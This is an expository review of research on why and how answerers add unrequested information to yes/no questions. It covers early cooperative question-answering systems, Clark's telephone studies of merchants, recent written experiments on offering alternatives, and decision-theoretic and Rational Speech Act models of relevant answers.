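In another application, HAM-ANS played a hotel manager trying to persuade the caller to book a room, and its builders designed it to describe the room favourably. When the caller asks whether the room has "a TV or radio", it gives the helpful and candid answer that there is a radio but no television. When the caller asks whether the room is well lit and seems to doubt the "yes", it mentions a big window. A system that can choose which true details to add can choose ones that serve the seller's purposes, which may differ from the caller's.

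### Preventing a false conclusion

The last reason to add information is to keep a true answer from misleading the questioner. Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe is false. Joshi and colleagues extend this rule so that, if a planned reply is true but may lead the hearer to infer something the speaker believes is false, the speaker should add whatever is needed to block the inference.

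Their simplest example is "Is Sam an associate professor?" Suppose that he is, and that most associate professors have tenure (a permanent post) but Sam doesn't. The answerer starts with the literal answer, "yes", and works out what the questioner would conclude from it. Unless they hear otherwise, people tend to assume that a member of a group has the properties most members have, so she would conclude that Sam has tenure. The answerer checks this against what he knows, finds that it is false, and replies, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

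This addition prevents a mistake that the answer itself would cause, so unlike a correction from CO-OP, it doesn't require any sign that the questioner is already mistaken. In a similar example from Finin and colleagues, someone asks for the combination of a door lock and hears, "It's 8-9-8, but Ira changes it every week." Without the second clause, the questioner would naturally assume that the number will still work next month.

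An expert's answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a student asks her adviser, "Can I drop CIS577?" after the deadline has passed. If he only says "No", she may conclude that she can't avoid failing, because she expects an adviser to mention any alternative he knows of. So he should add that she can take an incomplete, which gives her more time to finish the work. Joshi and colleagues describe several such cases. If there is no alternative, the adviser should say so, since otherwise she can't tell whether he has considered any. If she can drop the course but would still get a failing mark, he should warn her. If dropping it would work but there is a better option, he should mention it.

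They distinguish these cases from ones where leaving something out is unhelpful but not misleading. When a station clerk leaves out the departure time, nobody concludes that the train never leaves. But a student whose adviser doesn't mention that she can take an incomplete may well believe that she has no way out. Similarly, if a customer who asks for iced tea expects a good bartender to mention a near substitute, a bare "no" suggests that the bar has none. Mentioning the iced coffee then prevents a false belief as well as helping her get a drink.

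Finin and colleagues think this rule partly answers Grice's question of how much information a conversation requires. The speaker should give at least enough to keep the hearer from drawing a false conclusion. The least misleading answer can also be the shortest. If a user asks which ships have a doctor and the system lists them by name, she will probably assume that some other ships have none. If every ship has one, "all of them" is shorter and avoids that false conclusion.

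People can draw endless false conclusions from an answer, and an answerer who tried to prevent them all would never finish. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit the check to knowledge already in focus, which includes whatever the answerer needed for the literal answer. For example, the check covers Sam's tenure if the conversation has brought it up, but not his shoe size. They admit that they need to define this focus more precisely. The definition matters a great deal for a chat assistant, which can discuss almost anything, because a loose one could justify adding another caveat to nearly any reply.

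### Choosing among possible additions

These four lines of research each explain why an answerer might add a particular kind of information. Green and Carberry's *Interpreting and Generating Indirect Answers* (1999) gives a more general account of which additions fit with a yes or no. It treats a complete reply as a direct answer, called the nucleus, plus optional extra information, called satellites, each with a recognisable relation to the nucleus. If someone asks, "Are you going shopping tonight?", the answerer can follow "yes" with a condition ("If I finish my homework"), an elaboration ("I'm going to the mall") or a cause ("I need new running shoes"). After "no", he might give an obstacle, such as a car that won't start.

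To generate a reply, the program first plans the direct answer and its satellites. Separate rules, called stimulus conditions, represent the speaker's motive for including each satellite. The program then runs its own interpretation procedure on the plan to predict which parts the questioner could infer, and it produces an indirect answer by leaving these out. In one example, one speaker remarks that the other will probably get a car as soon as he arrives, and he replies, "I can't drive." The questioner can infer the "no". The explanation also saves her from asking "why not?" and is more polite than a flat contradiction.

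In Green and Carberry's account, indirect and over-informative answers are closely related because the same satellite can accompany "no" or replace it. They cite Anna-Brita Stenström's study of 25 English conversations, in which 13% of responses to polar questions were indirect. But a satellite can fit the answer and still be useless. For example, "I'm going to the mall" elaborates on "yes" whether or not the questioner cares where the shops are. The account therefore relies mainly on the stimulus conditions to keep out padding.

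An answerer may also have good reasons to add several things at once. Cheikes and Webber observe that researchers had modelled each kind of helpful addition separately and had largely ignored how to combine them. In a real email exchange they quote, a user asks whether there is a network link to another computer because he wants to send mail there. The consultant could say that a link exists, how many there are, or what type they are. Instead, she gives only the address format, from which he can infer that a link exists.

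Cheikes and Webber propose that a system should list all its options, rate them and then choose. It might reject an option because another makes it unnecessary, because something else matters more, or just to keep the reply short. They also propose that the system review its choices and add any explanation they require. In one exchange, for example, a consultant tells a user to contact "serge@cory" if he has further trouble, and then has to explain who that is. Their paper names the grounds for rejecting an option but gives no formula for weighing them, so it doesn't settle when to leave out a third useful detail.

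### Which reasons depend on the questioner's purpose

The reasons for adding information differ in how much the answerer must guess about why the questioner is asking. This matters for any system that takes questions from strangers. The table splits preventing false conclusions into two cases because only one requires guessing the questioner's goal.

| Reason to add something | Example of an addition | What the answerer must guess about her purpose |
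|---|---|---|
| Correct a false assumption | There are no linguistics courses | Nothing |
| Remove an obstacle | The train leaves at 3:15 | Her plan |
| Fill in predictable detail | The streets the bus turned between | Only what callers usually want |
| Prevent a false conclusion about what is normal | Sam doesn't have tenure | Little, beyond which topics are in focus |
| Prevent a false conclusion from an expert's silence | She can take an incomplete | The goal behind her question |

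Correcting a false assumption depends least on the questioner's purpose. A student, a dean and a journalist could all ask who failed the linguistics courses, and all of them would want to know that there weren't any. The warning about Sam's tenure depends on purpose only slightly more, although Joshi and colleagues say that the questioner's overall goals can affect what is in focus. Offering the incomplete depends on it much more, because the adviser has to infer that the student wants to avoid failing. If the student wants to drop the course because it clashes with a job, more time to finish the work may not help. Joshi and colleagues assume that the system has already inferred the right goal.

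These differences also apply to chat assistants. Suppose a user asks, "Has inflation fallen?", when it has fallen from 6% to 3%. Answering "Yes, but prices are still rising, only more slowly" prevents a common misunderstanding, whatever the user wants the answer for. Adding a paragraph on fixed-rate mortgages helps only if the assistant has guessed the user's plan correctly. Additions that prevent misunderstandings are therefore safer defaults than additions that serve a guessed plan. Assistants still need both kinds, because one that never guessed at a plan would often leave out the most useful thing it could say.

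### Hand-built knowledge and limited testing

Most of these methods needed knowledge that people had to enter by hand. To advise a student about dropping CIS577, Joshi and colleagues write out the conditions (she must be on the course, and the date must be before 16 November), the results of dropping it, and what she expects an expert to tell her. Advice about library fines would require a new set of actions and conditions. Plan inference has the same limitation, because a program can only recognise a plan if someone has described its actions. A program that answers travellers' questions at a station can reason about catching a train if someone has described that activity, but it needs another description to reason about meeting a passenger.

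This took a lot of work. Hoeppner and colleagues report that developing HAM-ANS's components took about 15 person-years over three years. The components served three applications: the hotel, the traffic scene and a database of fishery records. Even then, people had to add to the description of the traffic scene by hand. CO-OP was the exception, since Kaplan designed it to need only a dictionary and an ordinary database. Its corrections could carry over to a new subject without changes to the reasoning procedure, partly because they didn't depend on anyone's plans.

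There was little evidence that the additions helped people. Kaplan presents a sample session with an imaginary user, Allen and Perrault list the kinds of indirect request that their program can handle, and Joshi and colleagues argue from worked examples. These demonstrations show that the procedures can produce sensible replies, but not how often real questioners would want those replies or how often the procedures would add something useless.

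LUNAR, an older system that answered questions about moon rocks, had at least faced questions from the geologists it was meant for. Wermter and Lehnert (1990), in *A Survey of Question Answering in Natural Language Processing*, report that in informal tests in 1971 it could process about 78% of the geologists' queries, and that simple changes would have dealt with another 12%. These figures measure whether the system could handle a question, not whether its reply contained the right amount of information. The builders of the later systems relied largely on their own judgment, and on examples they had made up or collected, to decide what a helpful person would add.

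## What people volunteer when they are asked a question

The builders of these systems could have checked their judgment by asking people questions and recording their replies. Clark did this by telephone in the late 1970s, at about the time Kaplan was building CO-OP. His caller, a friendly-sounding 23-year-old woman with a Californian accent, made 950 calls to merchants in and around San Francisco for five experiments. She said "Hi", asked her question, thanked the person who answered, and wrote down the reply word for word. She called each merchant only once, and as far as the merchants knew, she was a customer.

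In one of Clark's experiments, a caller asked 30 shops "Do you close before seven tonight?", and most gave more information than the question literally called for. Only four stopped at yes or no, while 17 answered and then gave the closing time, and eight gave just the closing time. We can learn little from this about how a caller's purpose affects the answer, because nearly everyone who asks that question wants to know when the shop closes. Two of Clark's other experiments are more informative because they varied the caller's apparent reason for asking.

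### A bottle of bourbon

In the first of these, the caller asked 100 liquor merchants, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" A fifth is a bottle of about three-quarters of a litre. Nearly every shop in the area charged between $5.59 and $5.79 for it at the time, so the answer was yes. She began half the calls with "I want to buy some bourbon" and the other half with "I've got $5 to spend".

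| How the caller began | "Yes" only | "Yes" and the price | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to buy some bourbon" | 28% | 20% | 48% |
| "I've got $5 to spend" | 32% | 34% | 32% |

Clark expected the second opening to make merchants take the literal question more seriously. A caller with only $5 needs to know whether the bottle costs more than that, while a caller who wants bourbon may just be asking the price indirectly. Merchants said "yes" more often to the caller with $5 (66%, against 48%), but the difference was only nine merchants in 50 and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

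The merchants gave the price 68% of the time after the first opening and 66% after the second. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) says that Clark's merchants gave an exact price more often after the neutral opening, but that is true only of merchants who gave the price and nothing else. The caller's purpose seems to have affected whether merchants answered the literal question, but there is no sign that it affected how often they volunteered the price.

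Merchants may add the price because they have to know it to answer at all. In an earlier experiment, more than a third of the liquor merchants asked about prices had to leave the telephone to check. HAM-ANS would have added the price for the same reason. Clark's categories don't show whether anyone told the caller with $5 about a cheaper bourbon.

### Which cards a restaurant takes

Clark's last experiment is better evidence that additions depend on the questioner's purpose. The caller asked 200 restaurants around Palo Alto about credit cards, using four versions of the question for 50 restaurants each. Five cards were in local use: Visa, Master Charge, American Express, Diner's Club and Carte Blanche. The table covers only the restaurants that could truthfully say yes. One reply fits neither of the last two columns.

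| Question | Restaurants that could say yes | Said only "yes" | Said which cards they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you accept American Express cards? | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Do you accept credit cards? | 45 | 20 | 24 |
| Do you accept any kinds of credit cards? | 39 | 4 | 35 |

All the restaurants in the first two rows also took other cards, but only two of the 52 mentioned this. Clark proposed that restaurateurs inferred from the wording which cards the caller was likely to own. Someone who has only a Master Charge card will ask about Master Charge, and "yes" is all she needs to hear. Someone who has all five can ask about "credit cards", since any of them will do. "Any kinds of credit cards" suggests that the caller has several but not all, so she needs the list to check whether hers are on it.

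Restaurateurs also seem to have avoided misleading her. When she asked either of the two general questions, every restaurant that took only one card named it, but only 60% of those that took all five went on to say so. A bare "yes" suggests that any major card is acceptable, which would be false at the one-card restaurants but true at those that took all five. Joshi and colleagues wanted their systems to prevent this kind of false conclusion. Brevity can't fully explain the difference, because "we accept all major credit cards" is about as short as naming one card.

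The additions changed again when the answer was no. Of the 48 restaurants that didn't take the card she named, 16 told her something about other cards, either listing the ones they took or explaining that they took none. Another 16 restaurants answered no to one of the general questions, and six of these mentioned personal cheques, which nobody who answered yes did. The caller presumably wanted to pay for dinner without cash, so the restaurateurs who added something after "no" were helping with a problem that a "yes" would have solved. Several restaurateurs, however, told her that they accepted cash, which Clark calls "completely redundant".

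Clark thinks the restaurateurs were all guessing what the caller wanted, whether or not they listed their cards. He describes the lists as conditionally expected moves: the speaker offers the list as an answer if she was asking for it, and as useful information if she wasn't. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty when the addition is short. An unneeded list takes up a few seconds of the caller's time, while leaving out a list she needed could lead to another question or a wasted trip.

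*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended the credit card experiment with 25 participants. According to the documentation of Linglib, a code library of formal models of language, one of the three questions drew clearly fewer exhaustive answers than the other two, which hardly differed. The study is small, but it suggests that the effect of wording isn't limited to Californian restaurateurs in the 1970s.

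### The poodle behind the gate

A restaurateur who has taken hundreds of calls may have learned that people who ask about "any kinds of credit cards" want a list. He wouldn't need to think about which cards this caller has. Hawkins and colleagues (2015) used a guessing game in which such experience helps little.

Four animals are hidden behind four gates: a dalmatian, a poodle, a Siamese cat and a whale. The questioner has to find one of them, but only she knows which. The answerer knows where they all are. She may ask him one of four questions, "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?", and he replies by opening one gate. The researchers recruited 125 people online and excluded 11 who reported that the instructions had confused them. Everyone played both roles, choosing a question for each animal and a gate for each question.

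Suppose the questioner asks "dog?" The dalmatian and the poodle answer this equally well. But she could have asked "dalmatian?" if she had wanted the dalmatian. Her list has no "poodle?", so "dog?" is the closest she can get to asking for the poodle. Answerers strongly preferred to open the poodle's gate. They also tended to reveal the cat when asked "pet?" and the whale when asked "animal?", although all four animals would have been correct answers to "animal?". The preference was weakest for "pet?", but even there it was far too strong to be due to chance.

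The meaning of the question alone gives the answerer no reason to choose between the two dogs. To prefer the poodle, he has to consider what the questioner could have asked but didn't, and what this reveals about her goal. He would be right to prefer it, because people playing the questioner did ask "dog?" when they wanted the poodle. Similarly, the customer in the hotel bar would probably have asked for wine if she wanted Chardonnay, so her question about iced tea is evidence that she doesn't want wine.

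Each person answered all four questions, so someone could instead have matched each question to a different animal by elimination, without thinking about the questioner. The researchers limited learning by not showing players the outcome of any round, but this doesn't rule out matching. They also told answerers to keep the questioner's limited choice in mind, which is close to a hint. The game is therefore good evidence that people can infer a goal from a question, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. It also can't show how much people volunteer, since the answerer always opens exactly one gate.

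### Iced coffee but not Chardonnay

The iced tea example comes from the first of two experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues. They recruited 162 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded four who failed an attention check. The researchers wrote 30 short scenes, and each participant read four. Every scene ended with someone asking for an item that wasn't available, and listed three that were: a competitor option (iced coffee), a similar option that suited the purpose less well (soda) and an unrelated option (Chardonnay). Participants then typed a reply in their own words.

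The scenes came in pairs that reversed the roles of two items. For example, if iced coffee was the competitor and Chardonnay the unrelated option in one scene, they switched roles in the other. The result therefore couldn't come from people generally liking coffee or mentioning it more often than Chardonnay.

Tsvilodub and colleagues give the full breakdown in their 2025 paper:

| What the reply mentioned | Share of replies |
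|---|---|
| Only the competitor | 52% |
| No alternative | 20% |
| The similar option, alone or with the competitor | 18% |
| All three options | 10% |
| Only the unrelated option | 0% |

These figures leave out a mixed group of replies, such as those that explained why the item was unavailable or asked the customer a question. These replies also go beyond a bare "no", so the true share of people who added nothing was probably a little below 20%.

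More people might have listed everything if it had taken no effort. Participants had to type each item because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and they earned £0.60 however much they wrote. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this effort could be one reason why people gave fewer exhaustive answers than language models did. But it can't explain why most people didn't stop at "no", the shortest answer, or why they offered iced coffee instead of Chardonnay, which takes about as long to type. Effort matters mainly for whether people named one item or three, and even there, they may have kept the list short for the customer's sake.

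Tsvilodub and colleagues report that 453 other participants used sliders to rate how good each item would be for a person who wanted a particular item. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings that Linglib records are 96 for the item the person wanted, 57 for the competitor, 36 for the similar option and 24 for the unrelated one. The raters didn't see the scenes, but they ranked the items in the same order as how often people offered them. The replies were more selective than the ratings. Almost nobody offered the unrelated option by itself, although it scored only 12 points below the similar one.

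### The same question for a different purpose

This leaves open why people chose the iced coffee. It serves the customer's likely purpose, but it is also very similar to iced tea, since both are cold, caffeinated and non-alcoholic. A bartender looking only for the most similar drink in stock, without considering why the customer wanted iced tea, would probably have made the same offer.

The second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues separates the two explanations by changing the asker's purpose while keeping the question and the options the same. In one scene, a friend is hosting a sleepover. In the other, a roommate needs to pack a large mirror to move it. Both ask, "Do you have a blanket?" You have no blanket, but you can offer bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag or a carpet. The sleeping bag suits the sleepover and the bubble wrap suits the mirror. The researchers chose the pillow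 as the item most similar to a blanket, and the carpet as unrelated to either purpose.

A sleeping bag resembles a blanket equally whether someone is having a sleepover or packing a mirror. So if people choose what to offer by its general similarity to a blanket, they should make the same offer in both situations, but if they choose by purpose, the offer should change.

The researchers recruited 130 people and excluded 11. Each participant saw four of the 12 vignettes, each with only one of its two purposes, so nobody could compare the two scenes and guess what the experiment was testing. People mentioned items like the sleeping bag or the bubble wrap more often when the scene called for them. Nobody offered only the unrelated item, and only 10% of replies offered just the most similar item, the equivalent of the pillow, although a rule based on similarity would have made this the usual reply.

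People were less exact than this summary may suggest. Only 33% of replies named just the best option for the purpose. Another 33% named a different selection that left out the unrelated item, such as the sleeping bag and the pillow together, which is reasonable for a sleepover because a guest might well want both. Another 8% offered nothing, 3% listed all four items and 13% did something else. Bare refusals were less common than in the first experiment, perhaps because the scene stated the purpose and people could see more clearly what would help. But the two experiments used different scenes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

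Even if similarity depends on context, as its defenders could reply, the answerer has to know the questioner's purpose before he can tell which similarities matter. When someone wants a blanket to pack a mirror, the blanket is a kind of padding, so bubble wrap is the most similar item in the house.

Word association is a more serious rival explanation. "Sleepover" brings "sleeping bag" to mind, and packing a mirror brings "bubble wrap" to mind, so a participant might have made the right offer without reasoning about anyone's goal. We can't tell from the replies alone which of these happened.

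### How people justify the offer

Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people scenes like the one in the bar, each ending with a character saying "no" and offering the competitor. They asked the participants to explain why this was a reasonable reply and why it made sense to mention that item instead of another.

The researchers found that 43% of the explanations referred to the questioner's goals, wishes or preferences. Another 20% mentioned features relevant to the goal, such as being an iced drink without alcohol. A further 21% referred to general similarity, and 13% fitted none of these groups, in some cases because they mentioned only politeness. Explanations that referred to the goal, directly or through a relevant feature, were therefore about three times as common as those that referred to similarity.

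The researchers call this "mild" support for their view, which seems right. Participants were justifying someone else's reply after reading it, and people can give good reasons for a choice they would have made out of habit. The boundary between the groups is also unclear, since "They're both cold drinks" could be a remark about similarity or a short way of saying that the customer wants a cold drink.

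Separate research suggests that people don't always work out each other's goals from scratch. In *At the heart of human communication*, Bambini and Lecce (2025) introduce studies of how far understanding what speakers mean depends on reasoning about their thoughts, and conclude that this varies with age, task and situation. A bartender who has run out of iced tea every afternoon for a week probably offers iced coffee without any reasoning at all. His habit still serves the customer's purpose, because it developed from dealing with customers who wanted the same thing. But if a customer needed the tea for a recipe, a bartender thinking about her purpose might offer a tea bag, while one following habit would offer iced coffee.

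### From written scenes to conversation

In both of their experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues told participants to reply in a "harmless and helpful" way. The researchers were also testing language models, and developers commonly train chat assistants to meet much the same standard. But the instruction probably encouraged human participants to add information. Clark's merchants had no such instruction. Among restaurants that had to refuse a particular card, he puts the rate of offering further information about payment at 41%, about half the rate at which participants in the first written experiment suggested an alternative. The instruction can't explain the whole gap, because some restaurants took no cards and so could not suggest another. Even so, the written experiments are a better guide to which additions people choose than to how often they add anything.

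The scenes also made it easy to find something to offer, because they listed three or four items just above the question. A real bartender might have to think through dozens of drinks. The requested item was never available, so these experiments tested only what people add to "no". Clark's results suggest that people can add much less to "yes", since restaurants that took the card the caller named almost never told her about the others.

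All the participants in the written experiments were native English speakers in Britain or the United States. Most of the examples, like Clark's calls, involve a customer and a seller, though the blanket scenes involve friends and roommates. In a shop or a bar, the customer's purpose is especially easy to guess, and the seller usually benefits from helping.

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of people talking, have looked at a much wider range of situations. They find that people often treat a bare "yes" or "no" as inadequate. For example, someone who asks "Have you heard from Anna?" and gets only "Yes" will probably wait for more or ask what Anna said. Finnish speakers sometimes leave out the yes or no and respond directly to what they take to be the point of the question. The people in these recordings haven't been told to be helpful and aren't being paid a fixed fee to type answers.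 But a recording can't show what the same person would have said if the questioner had wanted something else, a comparison the blanket experiment makes possible.

Some of what people add in conversation gives no useful information. When students stopped other students on the Stanford campus and asked, "Could you tell me the time?", Clark found that about 47% of the replies included a needless "yes" or something like it. When his caller asked 30 shops, "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", none of the replies did. Clark attributes the difference to politeness, which probably matters more face to face than in an anonymous telephone call. This makes padding harder to identify, because a word that gives no information can still provide courtesy that the questioner wants.

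*How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know* (Neequaye, Lorson and Barnett, 2026) reports two experiments on imagined police interviews, with 318 and 292 participants. Participants imagined that they were informing on a drug-dealing gang. In one scene, the informant overhears that the gang prefers to sell "off-brand green-star oxycodone". The interviewer then asks either a specific question or a broad one that invites the informant to say anything about the discovery. Participants wrote down what they thought the interviewer wanted to know, which may differ from what they would have told him.

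The more specific the question, the more often people picked out the details that would answer it. This held whether the researchers had told them to be cooperative, half-cooperative or resistant. This suggests that working out what a questioner wants is a separate step from deciding whether to help, since even unhelpful people need to know what the questioner wants in order to withhold it.

In an earlier version of the study, most people thought the interviewer wanted to know everything, however specific the question was. They had to choose from a list of options that included "complete details", and Neequaye and colleagues suspect that the list influenced them. In the newer experiments, participants answered in their own words. The researchers were surprised to find that people were about as confident that they knew what the interviewer wanted after a broad question as after a specific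 one, although a broad question gave them much less information. Someone who misjudges the purpose of a vague question may therefore feel no need to check before giving a long answer.

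## Choosing an answer by the questioner's decision problem

Most people who played the bartender offered the iced coffee and left out the Chardonnay. To predict this, a model must assign a value to each answer the bartender could give. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines that value as action relevance, meaning how much the answer improves the choice the questioner is about to make.

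### What an answer is worth

According to van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, people ask questions because they have to choose between actions and don't know enough to choose well. A decision problem has three parts: the actions open to the questioner, the probability she gives to each possible state of the world, and the utility of each action in each state, which is a number for how good the outcome would be for her. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, weighted by the probabilities:

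EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

A rational questioner picks the action with the highest expected utility. This example uses the numbers for two of the three actions in Van Rooy's table, with a story added. Suppose someone is choosing between a museum and the beach, and thinks rain, sun and cloud are equally likely. The museum is worth 4 to her in rain and 1 otherwise. The beach is worth −2 in rain, 7 in sun and 4 under cloud. Her expected utility is 2 for the museum and 3 for the beach, so she plans to go to the beach.

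Now she asks a friend about the weather. Van Rooy gives two ways to value the reply. The value of sample information compares her best action, given the news, with the action she had planned. The utility value compares what she can expect after the news with what she expected before it. Applied to the beach example, they give these results:

| What she learns | What she does | Value of sample information | Utility value |
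|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | Museum | 6 | 1 |
| It will be sunny | Beach | 0 | 4 |
| It will be cloudy | Beach | 0 | 1 |
| It won't be sunny | Museum | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Under the first measure, news has value only if it changes her plan, so a forecast of sun has no value. Under the second, good news that confirms her plan has value, but bad news can have negative value, even when it keeps her from spending a wet afternoon on the beach.

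Neither measure fits people's judgments completely. People find it very helpful to have a suspicion confirmed, which counts against the first measure. Warstadt and colleagues give an example that counts against the second, in which a woman asks whether a new colleague is married because she would like to ask him out. "Yes" is an unwelcome answer, but it is hard to call it irrelevant. If people marked down bad news, we might expect complete answers to get systematically low relevance ratings in particular scenes. Warstadt and colleagues found no sign of this, though they don't rule out such an effect.

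The two measures agree about the value of a question, which is the average value of its possible answers and is never negative. Asking whether it will be rainy, sunny or cloudy is worth 2 on either measure. Van Rooy cites a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that implies a more detailed question is at least as useful as a less detailed one in every decision problem, if the information is free. An ideally rational customer could therefore expect to lose nothing by hearing everything the bar sells. Decision theory gives no reason to avoid an exhaustive answer unless we add a penalty for giving or receiving it.

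When effort counts, a shorter answer can be better than a complete one. Suppose a visitor asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" and can walk to either the station or the palace, both of which sell them. In the partition theory, "at the station" is incomplete because it doesn't settle whether the palace sells them too. Van Rooy says that an answer resolves a decision problem if one action is then at least as good as any other in every state that is still possible. "At the station" does this, and a complete list would not lead the visitor to a better choice, so Van Rooy ranks the shorter answer higher.

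This approach keeps Groenendijk and Stokhof's ranking of answers but applies it to the questioner's actions instead of her words. In the iced tea example, "no" ranked above "no, but we have iced coffee" when the answers were judged against the wording of the question. But the customer is choosing between ordering an iced coffee and leaving, and only the longer answer settles that choice. Mentioning soda as well would be unnecessary for a customer who prefers coffee to soda.

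### Whose beliefs count

Van Rooy's measures use the questioner's own probabilities. Benz (2004) objects in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* that these measures were designed for a person investigating nature, such as an oil company that explores two sites before deciding where to build a platform. Unlike nature, a human answerer chooses what to reveal, and he usually knows things that the questioner doesn't.

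In Benz's version of the newspaper example, both people know that the station has Italian papers with probability 2/3 and the palace with probability 1/3, so the visitor already intends to go to the station. "At the station", "at the palace" and "at both" would all get her a newspaper, and Benz thinks they should count as equally relevant. But the value of sample information is above zero only for "at the palace", because only that answer changes where she goes. The utility value does better here because it gives all three answers the same score.

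But neither measure accounts for what the answerer knows. Suppose the station's kiosk stocks Italian papers but has closed for the day. "There are Italian newspapers at the station" is still true, and just as valuable given the visitor's beliefs, but the answerer knows she will walk there for nothing.

Benz therefore treats question and answer as a game in which two people with the same interests take turns. The answerer solves the game backwards: he works out what the questioner would do after each possible answer, uses his own knowledge to judge each result, and gives the answer that leads to the best one. Benz and van Rooij later combined this method with van Rooy's decision problems in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate* (van Rooij is a later spelling of the same name).

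Benz and Stevens (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*, give another reason to model both people. A driver who is out of petrol and hears "There is a garage around the corner" doesn't conclude that the garage is closed. But if speakers always said the most relevant thing they could, the driver should conclude this, because saying that the garage was open would have been more relevant. They think any theory that simply maximises a measure of relevance will make mistakes like this, because it doesn't represent what the two people believe about each other.

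Even an answerer who knows that the questioner has a purpose must decide which purpose to serve. In another of Benz's examples, someone in Berlin says that she wants to take the next train to Potsdam and asks where she can buy a ticket. The answerer could name a shop, lead her to one, hand her a ticket, or tell her that there are no ticket inspectors on the trains today. Each reply serves a more distant goal than the one before, and the last is helpful only if she cares about reaching Potsdam and not about paying. The mathematics works for any of these goals, but someone must first choose one and put it into the utilities.

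### Speakers who are approximately rational

Benz's answerer always gives the best answer, whereas people in the same situation give different ones. The Rational Speech Act framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, allows for this by treating speakers as only approximately rational. *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives* sets out the basic version, which has three steps:

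1. A literal listener takes each utterance at face value. She rules out the states in which it is false and keeps her earlier beliefs about the rest.
2. The speaker gives each utterance a utility. This is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would then give to what he means, minus the cost to him of producing the utterance.
3. He chooses an utterance with a probability proportional to exp(α × utility).

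The number α sets how strictly he follows the utilities. If one utterance has a utility 1 higher than another, he says it about 2.7 times as often when α is 1, and about 20 times as often when α is 3. When α is 0 he chooses at random, and as α grows he comes closer to always choosing the utterance with the highest utility. This is the softmax rule.

In this basic version, the bartender has no reason to mention the coffee rather than the Chardonnay. Mentioning either drink halves the number of states the customer thinks possible, so both add the same amount of information.

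### Inferring a goal from a question

Hawkins and colleagues extended the framework to questions in 2015. In the basic version, a question has no utility because it conveys no information about the world by itself. Following van Rooy, they valued a question by what the questioner can expect to learn from the answer. They then compared three answerers on the game with the dalmatian, poodle, cat and whale behind four gates.

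The literal answerer considers only how much his answer reveals about the whole arrangement of animals. Opening any gate reveals where one animal is, so he chooses a gate at random. The explicit answerer tries to address the question as worded. He is equally likely to reveal the dalmatian or the poodle when asked "dog?", and equally likely to open any gate when asked "animal?".

The pragmatic answerer begins by inferring what the questioner wants to find, using Bayes' rule:

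P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the first term on the right, he imagines a questioner who expects an explicit answer. Asking "dog?" would find the dog she wants half the time, whether that is the poodle or the dalmatian. Asking "dalmatian?" would always find the dalmatian, so she is more likely to ask "dog?" when she wants the poodle.

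Hawkins and colleagues fit each model to the replies by adjusting a single number, α. The correlation between predicted and observed choices was 0.8 for the explicit answerer and 0.95 for the pragmatic one. The correlation is undefined for the literal answerer because its predictions never vary.

Easy cases can inflate these figures, even for a good model. The explicit answerer reaches 0.8 without inferring anyone's goal, presumably in large part because it gets the easy cases right, such as revealing the dalmatian when someone asks for the dalmatian. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* reports that the correlation in Frank and Goodman's original study, which was about picking out objects, drops from 0.99 to 0.87 when the trivial predictions of 0% and 100% are left out. A qualitative difference is better evidence for the pragmatic answerer. The explicit answerer predicts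 that people will open all four gates equally often when they hear "animal?", but people favoured the whale.

A second experiment tested whether questioners rely on this kind of inference. Hawkins and colleagues recruited 50 people and excluded ten. There were three pets, and the questioner wanted either the dalmatian or the poodle but could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?". To find the poodle, she should ask "cat?", because a pragmatic answerer would see that she could have asked for the dalmatian and didn't, and would infer that she wanted the other dog. People leaned towards "cat?", but the result just missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at each person's first try. In an earlier pilot, whose instructions gave fewer hints about the other player's thinking, people seemed to be a mixture of explicit and pragmatic reasoners. The pragmatic model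 may therefore be a better description of people who have had time or encouragement to think about the other player than of people in general.

Hawkins and colleagues also simulated Clark's calls about the price of whiskey. A bottle costs a whole number of dollars from $1 to $10, and the caller has one of three goals: to learn the price, to learn whether it is above $5, or to learn whether the shop takes credit cards. The credit card goal always has a probability of 40%. After "I'd like to buy some whiskey", the two price goals share the other 60% equally. After "I only have $5 to spend", they share it 9 to 1 in favour of learning whether the price is above $5. The merchant can name a price or say "yes" or "no", which carries a smaller penalty in the model.

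When the caller asks whether the whiskey costs more than $5, the pragmatic answerer gives the correct price with probability 0.18 after the first opening and 0.11 after the second. The probability of a correct yes-or-no answer rises from 0.44 to 0.49. The explicit answerer behaves identically in both cases because it does not use the opening remark.

The simulated effect is in the right direction for merchants who gave only the price. But the simulated merchant has to choose between "yes" and a price, whereas many of Clark's merchants gave both. The simulation therefore shows how a goal can shift an answerer between two kinds of reply, but not when he will say "yes" and then add something.

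### From goals to decision problems

In the 2015 models, a goal is something the questioner wants to find out. This definition is too narrow for the bar example. If the customer only wants to find out whether there is iced tea, "no" fully answers her question, and the bartender has no reason to mention coffee. The model has to represent what she would accept in place of iced tea.

In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues published a model called PRIOR-PQ, which replaces these goals with decision problems. It begins with an answerer who says only "yes" or "no". The questioner expects such an answer and chooses, with some randomness, the question that should most improve her decision. A pragmatic answerer then uses Bayes' rule to infer from her question which decision problems she may have, and chooses an answer to suit them.

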